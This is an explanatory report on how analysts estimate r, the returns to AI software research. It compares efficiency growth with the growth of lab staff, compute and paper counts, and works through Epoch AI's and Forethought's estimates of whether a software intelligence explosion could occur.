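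If every fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold gain in inference efficiency, inference efficiency grows at half the log rate of training efficiency. The regression's estimate of 0.99 a year for training efficiency would then become 0.50 for inference efficiency. The upper end of the range would be 0.99, if the two improve at the same rate, as they nearly did in image recognition.

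The conversion covers only progress in pretraining. Forethought lists several further techniques that reduce running costs, some of which developers apply after pretraining:

- distillation into smaller models
- sending easy tasks to a smaller model
- pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model
- quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits
- caching, which saves results so that a model doesn't have to recompute them, for example when an AI agent rereads the same text many times

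These techniques could explain why the price-based rate of 1.17 is higher than the converted range. But the rate's interval is wide (0.43 to 1.91), so the difference could also be noise.

### Tadepalli's pooled rate

Because the price-based estimate covers so few models and so short a period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency. The training studies measure compute directly and cover about a decade from 2012, but they don't measure inference efficiency. He gives the price-based estimate half the weight and each training estimate a sixth.

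| Estimate | Log growth rate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, from open-weight prices | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.585 |
| Pretraining compute at a fixed perplexity, from the regression | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.165 |
| Training compute at a fixed accuracy in image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.153 |
| Pretraining gains that are equal at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.015 |
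| Pooled rate | | 1 | 0.92 |

The pooled rate of 0.92 means that inference efficiency grows about 2.5-fold each year and doubles every nine months. Tadepalli's range is 0.42 to 2.02, or a doubling every 20 months to every four months. To get the width of this range, he converts each source's interval into a spread on a log scale and averages the four spreads with the same weights. The estimate for gains at every scale has no interval, so he uses the one from the regression.

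This method reflects the uncertainty within each source but not the disagreement between them. The estimate of 0.09 for gains at every scale has a sixth of the weight, yet it is far below the bottom of the range. Anyone who thinks that estimate has a one-in-six probability of being right should assign at least that probability to rates below 0.42, but Tadepalli's distribution assigns them only about 2.5%.

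The central value also depends on choices that the data don't settle. Tadepalli averages the rates rather than their logarithms, because the logarithmic method would also weight each source by its precision, and the precision of the lowest estimate is borrowed. A plain geometric average with his weights would give about 0.71. He also enters the training rates at full value, arguing that the two kinds of measurement agree because the price-based rate is close to the regression's. If each training gain carried over at half its log rate, the bottom of Forethought's range, the pooled rate would be 0.75. Leaving out the estimate for gains at every scale and rescaling the other weights would instead raise the pooled rate to 1.08. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is only slightly above one, so a rate of 0.71 or 0.75 would put it below the threshold.

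## How fast researchers and spending at the frontier labs have grown

The denominator of r is the growth rate of research inputs, so faster input growth means a lower r. No lab publishes its total research input, so analysts estimate it from the lab's headcount and compute spending, or use a substitute such as the number of published papers.

### Headcount

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's staff counts since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to estimate that its staff grew at a log rate of 0.85 a year, or about 2.3 times annually. They also say that AI companies in general almost double their staff each year, which would be a log rate slightly under 0.69.

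Most other estimates are similar. Cunningham and colleagues quote growth of 2 to 3 times a year, based partly on Epoch AI's 2026 data on total staff at frontier labs from 2023 to 2025. They also cite *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), whose figures for OpenAI and Anthropic cover 2022 to 2024. Tadepalli cites growth of about 140% a year at AI labs since ChatGPT (a factor of 2.4, or a log rate of 0.88). He credits the figure to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which used Epoch AI's data.

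These figures agree partly because several come from the same records. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database takes its numbers from company disclosures and media reports, and its staff table has only about 50 entries. Epoch AI also notes that the latest staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are older than the latest revenue figures.

With so few entries, the estimated growth rate depends on the fitting method. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, uses Epoch AI's numbers to estimate growth of 1.7 times a year for OpenAI and 3 times for Anthropic. The OpenAI figure is a log rate of 0.53 a year, against Ho and Whitfill's 0.85. Market-research firms often report higher headcounts. For OpenAI, the two kinds of source agreed until the end of 2023 but have since differed by about a factor of two. If a gap of that size opened over two years, it would change the measured log growth rate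 by about 0.35 a year. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

Headcount growth has also been uneven. OpenAI had 52 staff in 2016, according to Epoch AI, and The Information reported 375 in February 2023 and 770 later that year. Headcount grew at a log rate of only about 0.3 a year from 2016 to February 2023, then roughly doubled in less than a year. The growth rate therefore more than doubled around the time of ChatGPT's release.

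Current and cumulative research therefore grew at different rates. Suppose headcount grew at 0.3 a year for a long time and then at 0.85 a year for three years. Cumulative person-years would have grown at only about 0.55 a year over those three years, because the total still includes the slower period. Dividing by 0.85 instead of 0.55 would then give too low a value of r.

### Compute spending

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a log rate of 1.3). A November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts the growth at 3-fold a year for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. That figure counts chips rather than dollars and covers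 far more than the frontier labs.

| Input | Source | Times per year | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, since late 2022 | Ho and Whitfill | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI staff | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Anthropic staff | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | 3 | 1.10 |
| AI-lab staff, since late 2022 | Davidson and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Frontier-lab staff, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 2–3 | 0.69–1.10 |
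| OpenAI compute spending, since late 2022 | Ho and Whitfill | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI compute spending | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic compute spending | Epoch AI, November 2026 | 4 | 1.39 |
| World AI computing capacity | Epoch AI | 3.3 | 1.19 |

A lab's total compute bill includes the cost of serving users, which isn't a research input. If that cost has grown faster than spending on research compute since ChatGPT's release, using the total overstates the growth of research inputs and makes the estimate of r too low.

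Final training runs are a smaller problem. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies.

### Why spending shares serve as weights

Write research input as R = F(L, K), where L is the number of researchers and K is experimental compute. If both inputs grow, the growth rate of R is

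g_R = e_L · g_L + e_K · g_K

Here e_L is the percentage by which research input rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%, and e_K is the same for compute. Economists call these elasticities. Nobody observes them directly, but they can be inferred from a lab's budget.

Suppose a lab spends $200 million on compute and $100 million on researchers, and that this split gets it the most research for its money. An extra dollar must then buy the same amount of research whether it goes to compute or to researchers. Raising compute by 1% costs $2 million, while raising the number of researchers by 1% costs $1 million. The extra compute must therefore produce twice as much research as the extra researchers, so e_K is twice e_L.

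If doubling both inputs also doubles R, the two elasticities add up to one. They must then be 2/3 and 1/3, which are the shares of spending. With S_K as the compute share, the formula becomes

g_R = S_K · g_K + (1 − S_K) · g_L

As Cunningham and colleagues explain, we can assume without loss of generality that R doubles when both inputs double. R is only an index, and the stepping-on-toes parameter λ accounts for any inefficiency from having more people and machines working at once.

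The argument needs competitive markets, in which a lab can hire as many researchers and rent as many chips as it wants at the going price. It also needs the lab to choose its mix of inputs well.

A chip shortage breaks the first condition. If a lab wants to buy more compute at the current price but can't, an extra dollar of compute would be worth more than an extra dollar of salaries, so the elasticity of compute is higher than its share of spending. Since compute has grown faster than staff, the formula then understates input growth, and the true r is lower. If the scarce input is instead good researchers, whom a lab can attract only by raising pay for everyone, the formula overstates input growth, and the true r is higher.

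Cunningham and colleagues add that the shares are informative even if labs don't optimize perfectly, because a budget still reflects what the lab believes each input is worth. Either way, the weighted average must lie between the two growth rates, which with Ho and Whitfill's figures means between 0.85 and 1.3.

### OpenAI's budget and the compute share

In 2024 OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. The compute share is therefore 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%.

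Ho and Whitfill think this compute share is probably too low. They get about 75% when they count only the pay of research staff, add equity (the shares employees receive on top of salaries) and include a broader set of R&D costs. Leaving out non-research staff raises the compute share, while adding equity lowers it. To reach 75% with $1 billion of compute, research pay would have to be about $333 million including equity. If research pay were still $700 million, compute would have to be $2.1 billion.

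They average 59% and 75% to get 67%. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI reached a similar split in 2024 by a different method, estimating that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A February 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is titled "Compute accounts for the majority of expenses of AI companies", but those expenses include the compute used to serve users.

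With a share of 0.67, input growth is

g_R = 0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85 ≈ 1.15

or about 3.2 times a year. The uncertainty about the share barely affects this result. A share of 0.59 gives 1.12 and a share of 0.75 gives 1.19, because the two inputs have grown at fairly similar rates.

The compute share may also have risen since 2024. If compute spending grows at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85 while pay per person stays constant, the share rises from 59% to about 78% in two years. Pay would have to rise by more than half every year to keep the share at 59%. A share of 78% raises input growth only to 1.20, but it cuts labour's weight from 0.41 to 0.22, and the gap between labour-only returns and r depends on that weight.

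Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and compute both triple each year, so the weighted average of their growth rates is ln(3), or 1.10, whatever share each is given.

Tadepalli bases his central value of 0.86 on staff growth alone, averaging the rates from Ho and Whitfill and from Davidson and colleagues. He leaves out experimental compute because the only compute in his model is the compute that runs AI researchers. The weighted rate of 1.15 is the top of his range. He set the bottom, 0.64, so that the ratio of 0.86 to 0.64 matches the ratio of 1.15 to 0.86, rather than taking it from a measurement. For the same rate of efficiency growth, r is a third higher with an input rate of 0.86 than with 1.15.

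### Errors in the proxies

Epoch AI's staff counts cover all employees, and it found from job postings that the labs also hire salespeople, product teams and staff for government work. If those groups have grown faster than the research teams since ChatGPT became a product, headcount overstates the growth of research labour. For example, if OpenAI's total staff grew 2.3 times a year but its research staff only 1.7 times, the weighted rate would fall from 1.15 to 1.05, and r would rise by about 10%. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers.

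Headcount does not reflect changes in the average quality of researchers. A lab that grows this quickly may have to hire less experienced people, in which case research labour has grown more slowly than headcount and r is higher than estimated. Large budgets could also have let the labs attract better people, which would make r lower than estimated. The error is limited because labour has only a third of the weight in research input. A decline of 10% a year in average quality would lower input growth by about 0.03.

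The law of motion uses quantities of inputs, but Ho and Whitfill measure compute in dollars. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in their study of prices, compute has grown at a log rate of about 1.56 a year rather than 1.3. The weighted rate becomes 1.33, which lowers r by about 13%. A shortage that pushed up the price of chips would have the opposite effect.

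The same correction applies to an estimate based on total research spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that input growth equals spending growth minus the average growth of input prices, weighted by the same shares. Suppose research spending grows at 1.5 a year, the price of compute falls at 0.26 and pay rises at 0.30. With weights of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on pay, the average input price falls by about 0.07 a year, so inputs grow at 1.57. They know of no existing price index that suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

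A lab with three times as much compute can't run any more experiments than before if each one has to be three times as large. Whitfill and Wu therefore analysed their data in two ways, once with total research compute and once adjusting for the size of the leading models at the time. The two analyses led to opposite conclusions about whether labour can replace compute.

The choice also has a large effect on the measured growth of inputs. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, a log rate of 1.50, and research compute, adjusted for prices, has grown at a log rate of about 1.56. The number of frontier-size experiments a lab can run has therefore barely changed. The weighted rate drops from 1.15 to about 0.32, which would make r more than three times as high. This is an extreme case, since researchers learn a great deal from small experiments, but even a partial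 adjustment would have a larger effect than most of the other corrections.

**AI tools.** AI tools may make researchers more productive. If so, headcount understates the growth in research effort, and the estimate of r is too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate.

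If AI tools doubled researchers' output over two years, labour would grow by an extra 0.35 a year, input growth would rise by about 0.11, and r would fall by about 9%. The error is probably small for data that end in 2025, since an early-2025 METR experiment found that AI tools slowed software developers down. It is likely to be larger for later data.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research inputs are now growing much faster. The weighted average doesn't support that inference on its own. If agents go from 0.05% to 5% of a fixed amount of research compute, experiments fall from 99.95% to 95%. The growth in compute for agents then offsets the decline in compute for experiments. Input growth rises only if total compute grows faster or if the agents add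 more to research than the experiments they displace.

The labs' models also depend on research done elsewhere. Much of OpenAI's work draws on academic papers, but its headcount and compute spending don't include the academics who wrote them or the compute they used. Ho and Whitfill expect that academia's staff and compute have grown more slowly than the labs', so including them would lower estimated input growth and raise the estimate of r. They can't make this correction because nobody has good data on how much compute academics have used over time.

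Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, a log rate of 0.21. If outside research supplied a third of the input behind a lab's progress and grew at that rate, total input would grow at a log rate of about 0.84 instead of 1.15, and r would be 37% higher. The right weight for outside research could be much smaller than a third, since outsiders can rarely test their ideas at the scale of a frontier model.

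## Epoch AI's estimates from growth rates and paper counts

The 2024 survey of estimation methods by Erdil and colleagues covered chess engines and four other kinds of software, but not language models. Ho and Whitfill added two estimates for language models in November 2025, both based on published rates of training efficiency. Comparing efficiency with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute gives an r just below one, while comparing it with the number of research papers gives an r above one.

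### The ratio for OpenAI

The first estimate assumes steady growth and divides the growth of training efficiency by the weighted growth of OpenAI's compute and staff, with the compute share e_K as the weight on compute:

r = g_S / (e_K · g_K + (1 − e_K) · g_L)

Ho and Whitfill set g_S at 1.1 a year, which means that a model of fixed performance takes about a third as much training compute each year as it did the year before. The denominator is 1.15, so the result is

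r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

At this value, and with λ at 1, each doubling of software would take about 3% longer than the one before. Over a few doublings, this would be indistinguishable from steady exponential growth. The value also applies only to a feedback loop that needs no extra compute for experiments. If only labour increased, returns would be about a third as large.

The estimate of r is only slightly below the threshold of one. Training efficiency growing at a rate of 1.1 a year doubles every 7.6 months, and r would be one if it doubled every 7.2 months. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish these doubling times.

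Varying the compute share between 0.59 and 0.75 moves r only from 0.99 to 0.93. Other uncertainties about the inputs matter more. Measuring compute in quantity instead of dollars lowers r to 0.83. If research staff grew more slowly than total staff, r could rise to 1.05, and giving outside research a third of the weight would raise it to about 1.3.

The two growth rates also come from different years. The regression on published models, a common source for efficiency rates of about this size, ends in 2023, while the staff and spending figures begin in November 2022. The mismatch doesn't matter if software progress was constant. If progress sped up after 2023, an efficiency growth rate of 1.1 is too low for the years in which OpenAI's inputs grew at 1.15. One estimate of efficiency growth that includes post-training is 1.27, which gives an r of 1.10.

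### What the interval on training efficiency does to r

The regression gives a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table divides the corresponding growth rates by two measures of input growth.

| Doubling time of training efficiency | Log growth rate | r with staff alone (0.85 a year) | r with staff and compute (1.15 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.66 | 1.96 | 1.44 |
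| 7.6 months (Ho and Whitfill's rate) | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| 14 months | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

In both columns, r ranges from below one to above one, so the uncertainty about training efficiency would leave it unclear whether r exceeds one even if we knew the growth of research inputs exactly. At the central value of 8 months, r is above one (1.22) if research inputs include only staff and below one (0.90) if they also include compute.

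The staff-alone column is not an estimate of labour-only returns, since it ignores the contribution of experimental compute.

We assume the regression's log rate is lognormally distributed, with a median of 0.99 and 95% of the probability between 0.58 and 1.85. Then r has about a 30% chance of exceeding one if the denominator includes staff and compute, and about 70% if it includes only staff.

Those odds assume the regression is unbiased. Whitfill (2025) doubts this in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A lab may well spend more compute on a model because its algorithm is good in ways the data don't record, and the regression then can't correctly separate the algorithm's effect on loss from the effect of compute. An interval from resampling the same data doesn't account for this error.

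### Counting papers

For their other estimate, Ho and Whitfill replace staff and compute with the number of published papers. They take the counts from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work that labels papers by topic. For language models, they count papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Requiring both labels leaves out a large body of older language research that didn't use neural networks.

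Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors in their 2024 survey. Ho and Whitfill prefer to count papers because more productive researchers publish more, so a paper count reflects some differences in productivity as well as the number of researchers.

The resulting central estimate for language models is above one, and higher than those for image recognition and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ho and Whitfill note that dividing all their estimates by three would put them all below one, so the language-model estimate must be below three. They write that the 90% interval for language models "exceeds one as well", but they describe the uncertainty as very large and say that their estimates, taken together, straddle the threshold of one.

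This result probably differs from 0.96 because of the denominator, the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, a ratio above one means that the number of papers grew more slowly than that, whereas OpenAI's inputs grew at 1.15. A broad measure of research, such as a paper count, usually differs in this way from a narrow one, such as a single lab's inputs.

Neither denominator is clearly right. Most of the work at a frontier lab is training models, and Ho and Whitfill point out that a paper count doesn't directly measure the people who do it. If labs also publish a smaller share of their work as they grow, the number of papers rises more slowly than the amount of research, and the estimate of r is too high.

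### The Bayesian method and its prior

For the paper counts, Ho and Whitfill use a statistical method from Erdil and colleagues instead of dividing one growth rate by the other. They can't fit the law of motion in the ordinary way because it has three unknowns (a, λ and β) and random variation adds at least one more, so a fit needs at least four measurements of efficiency. For language models they have only one average growth rate, which is equivalent to two measurements, a starting level and a final level.

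Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of each parameter. It then gives more weight to the values that make the observed data likely, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior.

To calculate how likely the data are, Erdil and colleagues add noise to the law of motion:

dS/S = a · S^(−β) · R^λ · dt + σ · S^(−β/2) · R^(λ/2) · dW

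The first term is the same law as before. In the second, dW is random noise and σ sets its strength. The exponents in the second term are half those in the first, so that increasing research effort has the same effect as speeding up time. For example, a change that makes expected progress four times as fast only doubles the size of the random fluctuations. This version of the law also has an exact solution for the probability of reaching any final level of efficiency from a given start, so it can be used with only two measurements.

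They choose deliberately vague priors. For both λ and β they use a half-Cauchy distribution, which covers all positive numbers and has a median of 1 and a very long tail. It puts 5% of the probability below 0.08 and 5% above 12.7. Since r is the ratio of λ to β, its prior also has a median of 1, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. On a logarithmic scale, the prior for r is highest at 1 and falls slowly on either side. Relative to r = 1, a value of 2 gets 92% as much weight, 4 gets 74% and 10 gets 47%.

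The prior for the constant a has to be set differently because a's units depend on λ and β. For each candidate pair of λ and β, Erdil and colleagues centre the prior so that software initially grows at r times the growth rate of research input. This is the only rate at which both can keep growing exponentially. The researchers chose it because they observe joint exponential growth in many fields.

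Centring the prior on exponential growth favours values of r close to the plain ratio of growth rates, because such values explain the observed growth without chance fluctuations or a change in the growth rate. The pull toward one comes instead from the priors on λ and β. Together, the three priors put the typical estimate between the ratio and one, as the 2024 results show.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency in the data | Ratio of growth rates | Posterior median of r | 90% interval |
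|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | about 13 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles), 1997–2018 | about 10 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | about 4 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming (optimization under constraints), 1998–2018 | about 3 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The prior matters most where software has improved least. When efficiency has doubled many times, growth has had time to settle at its long-run rate, so the starting rate hardly matters and the data keep r close to the ratio. Linear programming efficiency doubled only about three times in twenty years, so its median estimate of r is most of the way from 1.51 down to 1, and the top of its interval is more than twelve times the bottom.

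All four ratios are above one, so we can't tell from the table whether the pull is toward one or downward in general. Erdil and colleagues describe one source of a general downward pull: when progress is much slower than the assumed starting rate, the method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r. For this reason, they call the choice of starting rate "quite significant."

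Pretraining efficiency for language models doubled about fifteen times between 2012 and 2023. If the pattern in the table holds, the prior had little effect on the language-model estimate, and the estimate's central value is close to efficiency growth divided by paper growth. The main weakness would then be the paper count, which the method takes as given.

The intervals are much narrower than the prior, even though the update used only one data point. They are valid only if the law of motion is right, which can't be tested with one data point. Erdil and colleagues still prefer this method to plain division, which depends on the same law and gives no measure of uncertainty.

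### What a single trend leaves out

The Bayesian method returns separate distributions for λ and β, but these carry little information because steady growth determines only their ratio, r. For example, setting both parameters to 0.5, 1 or 2 gives an r of 1 and reproduces the same past growth.

The same r can lead to different futures, depending on λ. If automation multiplied research input tenfold overnight, the pace of progress would at first rise about 3.2 times with λ = 0.5, tenfold with λ = 1, and a hundredfold with λ = 2. So r can indicate whether progress would then speed up or slow down, but not how large the initial jump would be.

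The data constrain these parameters only loosely. For image recognition, the 2024 median for λ was 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. A value above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, though they hope that the ratio is still reasonably well estimated.

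More years of data don't necessarily help separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues show that if the logarithms of input and efficiency have correlation ρ, the effective number of observations for this purpose is the actual number times 1 − ρ². In the American productivity data the correlation is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three.

Computer chess is the exception, because the amount of testing on the Stockfish engine rose and fell while its efficiency kept improving. Using 255 efficiency measurements and daily test counts, Erdil and colleagues could estimate both parameters, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In its summary of these results, Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because it has the best data, and treats this estimate of r as weak evidence against accelerating progress.

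Simply dividing one growth rate by the other can give a badly wrong estimate. In the same chess data, testing grew 23% a year and efficiency grew 55% a year. Dividing efficiency growth by testing growth gives about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value, which is below one.

The reason is that growth approaches its long-run rate slowly. Under the law of motion, a small gap between the current and long-run growth rates shrinks at a rate of about λ · g_R a year. For Stockfish that is 0.39 × 0.23, or about 0.09, so half the gap remains after nearly eight years. The data cover only about eleven years, from 2013 to 2024, and include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network to judge positions.

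Research input at OpenAI grew about five times as fast as in chess. If λ were the same in both cases, half of any gap would close in about a year and a half, and about three quarters within three years. The ratio of 0.96 is therefore less affected by this error than the chess ratio was, although nobody knows λ for language models and the starting gap could have been large.

With a detailed record, researchers can also test whether their measure of research affects progress at all. Erdil and colleagues could reject the hypothesis of no effect for chess (p = 0.004) but not for the American economy, despite 66 years of growth data. There is no such test for language models, and the method would produce an estimate of r even if the number of papers had no effect on progress.

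Even in chess, progress may attract research as well as result from it, because developers may put more effort into a field when it looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding an outside event that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none they trusted.

### Ho and Whitfill's objections and the experiments they propose

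Ho and Whitfill criticize their own data on similar grounds. Their paper count leaves out ideas from other fields, just as their lab-based measure leaves out academic research. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, an idea that drew heavily on work in image recognition. A count of language papers omits that work. Adding all image-recognition papers would fix this, but would also include many that have nothing to do with language models.

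Ho and Whitfill also question the law of motion. Economists designed it for settings where research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would raise research input by orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the range in which anyone has checked the equation.

One fault of the law is that it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it allows almost unlimited progress almost immediately, but real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested replacing research input with a combination of research input and the current software level that behaves roughly like the smaller of the two.

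A simple version of such a combination is 1/(1/S + 1/R). If S and R are both 10, it equals 5. Raising R to 1,000 gives only 9.9, and the result stays below 10 however much research is added, until software improves. Trammell's change removes the instant explosion, but Ho and Whitfill note that it also makes the parameters harder to estimate. In a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argues that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining research could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

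Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the existing data won't settle these points, so they propose experiments. One set would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider an explosion less likely, though they add that AI systems might improve data too, by filtering it or writing new training problems.

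Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Random budgets would rule out reverse causation, because no one could give more compute to projects that already looked promising. They would also make it possible to measure the effect of compute directly instead of inferring it from spending, as with the ratio for OpenAI. This effect is still in dispute, since Whitfill and Wu got two opposite results.

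A further set of experiments would test whether algorithms found in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding improvements using small runs. Some early evidence suggests that these algorithms don't usually carry over. Josephson's team at XLab, a group at the University of Chicago, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*).

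The last kind of experiment is the hardest to carry out because testing whether an algorithm works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge few organizations have. Even good experimental data could be analyzed with a faulty model. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the debate, but think they would now add more than further analysis of the same records.

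## Forethought's 2025 estimates and their adjustments

Forethought estimated r twice in 2025, both times starting from image recognition instead of language models. In March, Eth and Davidson gave a range of 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. In August, Davidson and Houlden estimated labour-only returns at 1.2 after five adjustments, with intermediate estimates as high as 4.

The starting value for r is Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, about 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Because that range extends below one, the starting value alone does not establish that r exceeds one.

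Neither paper divides the growth of language-model efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Eth and Davidson come closest, noting that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI estimated r for language models to be at least as high as for vision. Davidson and Houlden mention the same analysis in a footnote but don't adjust for it, because they consider it speculative and the difference probably minor. Of the estimates Epoch AI published that November, the one based on the paper count is above the value for vision, and the OpenAI ratio of 0.96 is below it.

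### The March 2025 range

The March report uses language-model data to set the speed of software progress before AI takes over the research, but not to estimate r. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of 6 months, as a compromise between 8 months for training and about 4 for inference. Dividing the growth rate this implies by the 1.15 a year at which OpenAI's inputs grew would have given an r of 1.2.

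Forethought considered estimates of r from other fields, including the four besides vision that Epoch AI had studied, where the central estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5. It gave these less weight because the chess engines, logic solvers and optimization programs in that data mostly don't use deep learning, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures the data a system needs rather than the compute.

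Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson's 2021 survey *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* found a median gain of 28% a year on very large problems. American programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer-science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Using log growth rates gives 3.4 to 4.4, depending on whether degrees or jobs are used to measure research effort.

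Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this result. One weakness is that close to half of the algorithm families in the survey hardly improved. The median family is only just outside that group, so a slightly different sample could have put the median, and therefore r, near zero.

Forethought then adjusts r upward for two reasons. The first is that gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better post-training and from techniques that let a model produce text faster. Forethought thinks this could raise r by up to a factor of two. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training had recently been worth a tripling of training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold yearly gain from training algorithms. The second is that efficiency measures miss new capabilities, which could plausibly raise r by another factor of two.

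The Anthropic comparison supports doubling r only if research on post-training grew no faster than other research. Post-training of language models is a young field, so its workforce may well have grown faster, and the adjustment should then be smaller.

Doubling 1.4 twice gives 5.6, but Forethought's best guess is 1 to 4. It must have discounted some of the increase, but it shows no calculation. Forethought then halves the range to 0.5 to 2, also by judgement, because the number of chips would be fixed. Researchers would have no extra compute for experiments, and they could no longer find algorithms that only work on larger machines than anyone had used before. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if work that needs less compute, such as prompting and scaffolding (the tools and code around a model), can achieve a lot. Forethought notes in a footnote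 that a more sophisticated analysis would estimate separately how software progress responds to labour and to compute.

The midpoint of 0.5 to 2 on a log scale is 1. This fits the forecast in another footnote, where Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware between 30% and 60%. They were reluctant to give a number because they didn't want readers to anchor on it.

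### The chain from 1.4 to 1.2

The August paper simulates what happens after AI takes over AI research, and the simulation requires a probability distribution for labour-only returns rather than a rough range. Davidson and Houlden replace the single halving with separate adjustments, which the table lists in order. The last column shows what the final estimate would be if only that adjustment were left out, treating the subtraction at the end as a 30% cut.

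| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Main support | Final r without this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.4 | Epoch AI's data on computer vision | |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments, studies of human productivity | 0.6 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement | 0.8 |
| No growth in experimental compute | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement | 1.6 |
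| Fixed scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of image-recognition efficiency | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen as software improves | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A guess at how far software is from its limits | 1.7 |

Without either of the upward adjustments, the estimate falls below one.

### Converting better models into more copies

The largest upward adjustment accounts for labs using better training methods to make more capable models, not just to run more copies. Davidson and Houlden measure both gains in one unit by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

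Forethought then asks how many such doublings a lab gets when its training methods become twice as efficient. With the same training compute, the lab can now make a model that would previously have needed twice as much. This model does more useful work per unit of compute spent running it, a gain of N doublings. It is also smaller than an equally capable model trained with the old methods. By the Chinchilla rule, doubling the training compute makes a model √2 times larger, and the lab avoids that increase. Running the model therefore takes √2 times less compute, which adds half a doubling, for a total gain of N + 0.5.

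Toy machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7, so N is about 1.2. Studies of human productivity suggest a total of 2.5, so N is about 2. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and uses a total of 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

Neither kind of evidence measures AI systems doing AI research, and both concern modest differences in ability. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that the conversion makes sense for systems far beyond human level, because a few months into a software intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might have ideas that human-level researchers working in parallel could not reach, however many there were.

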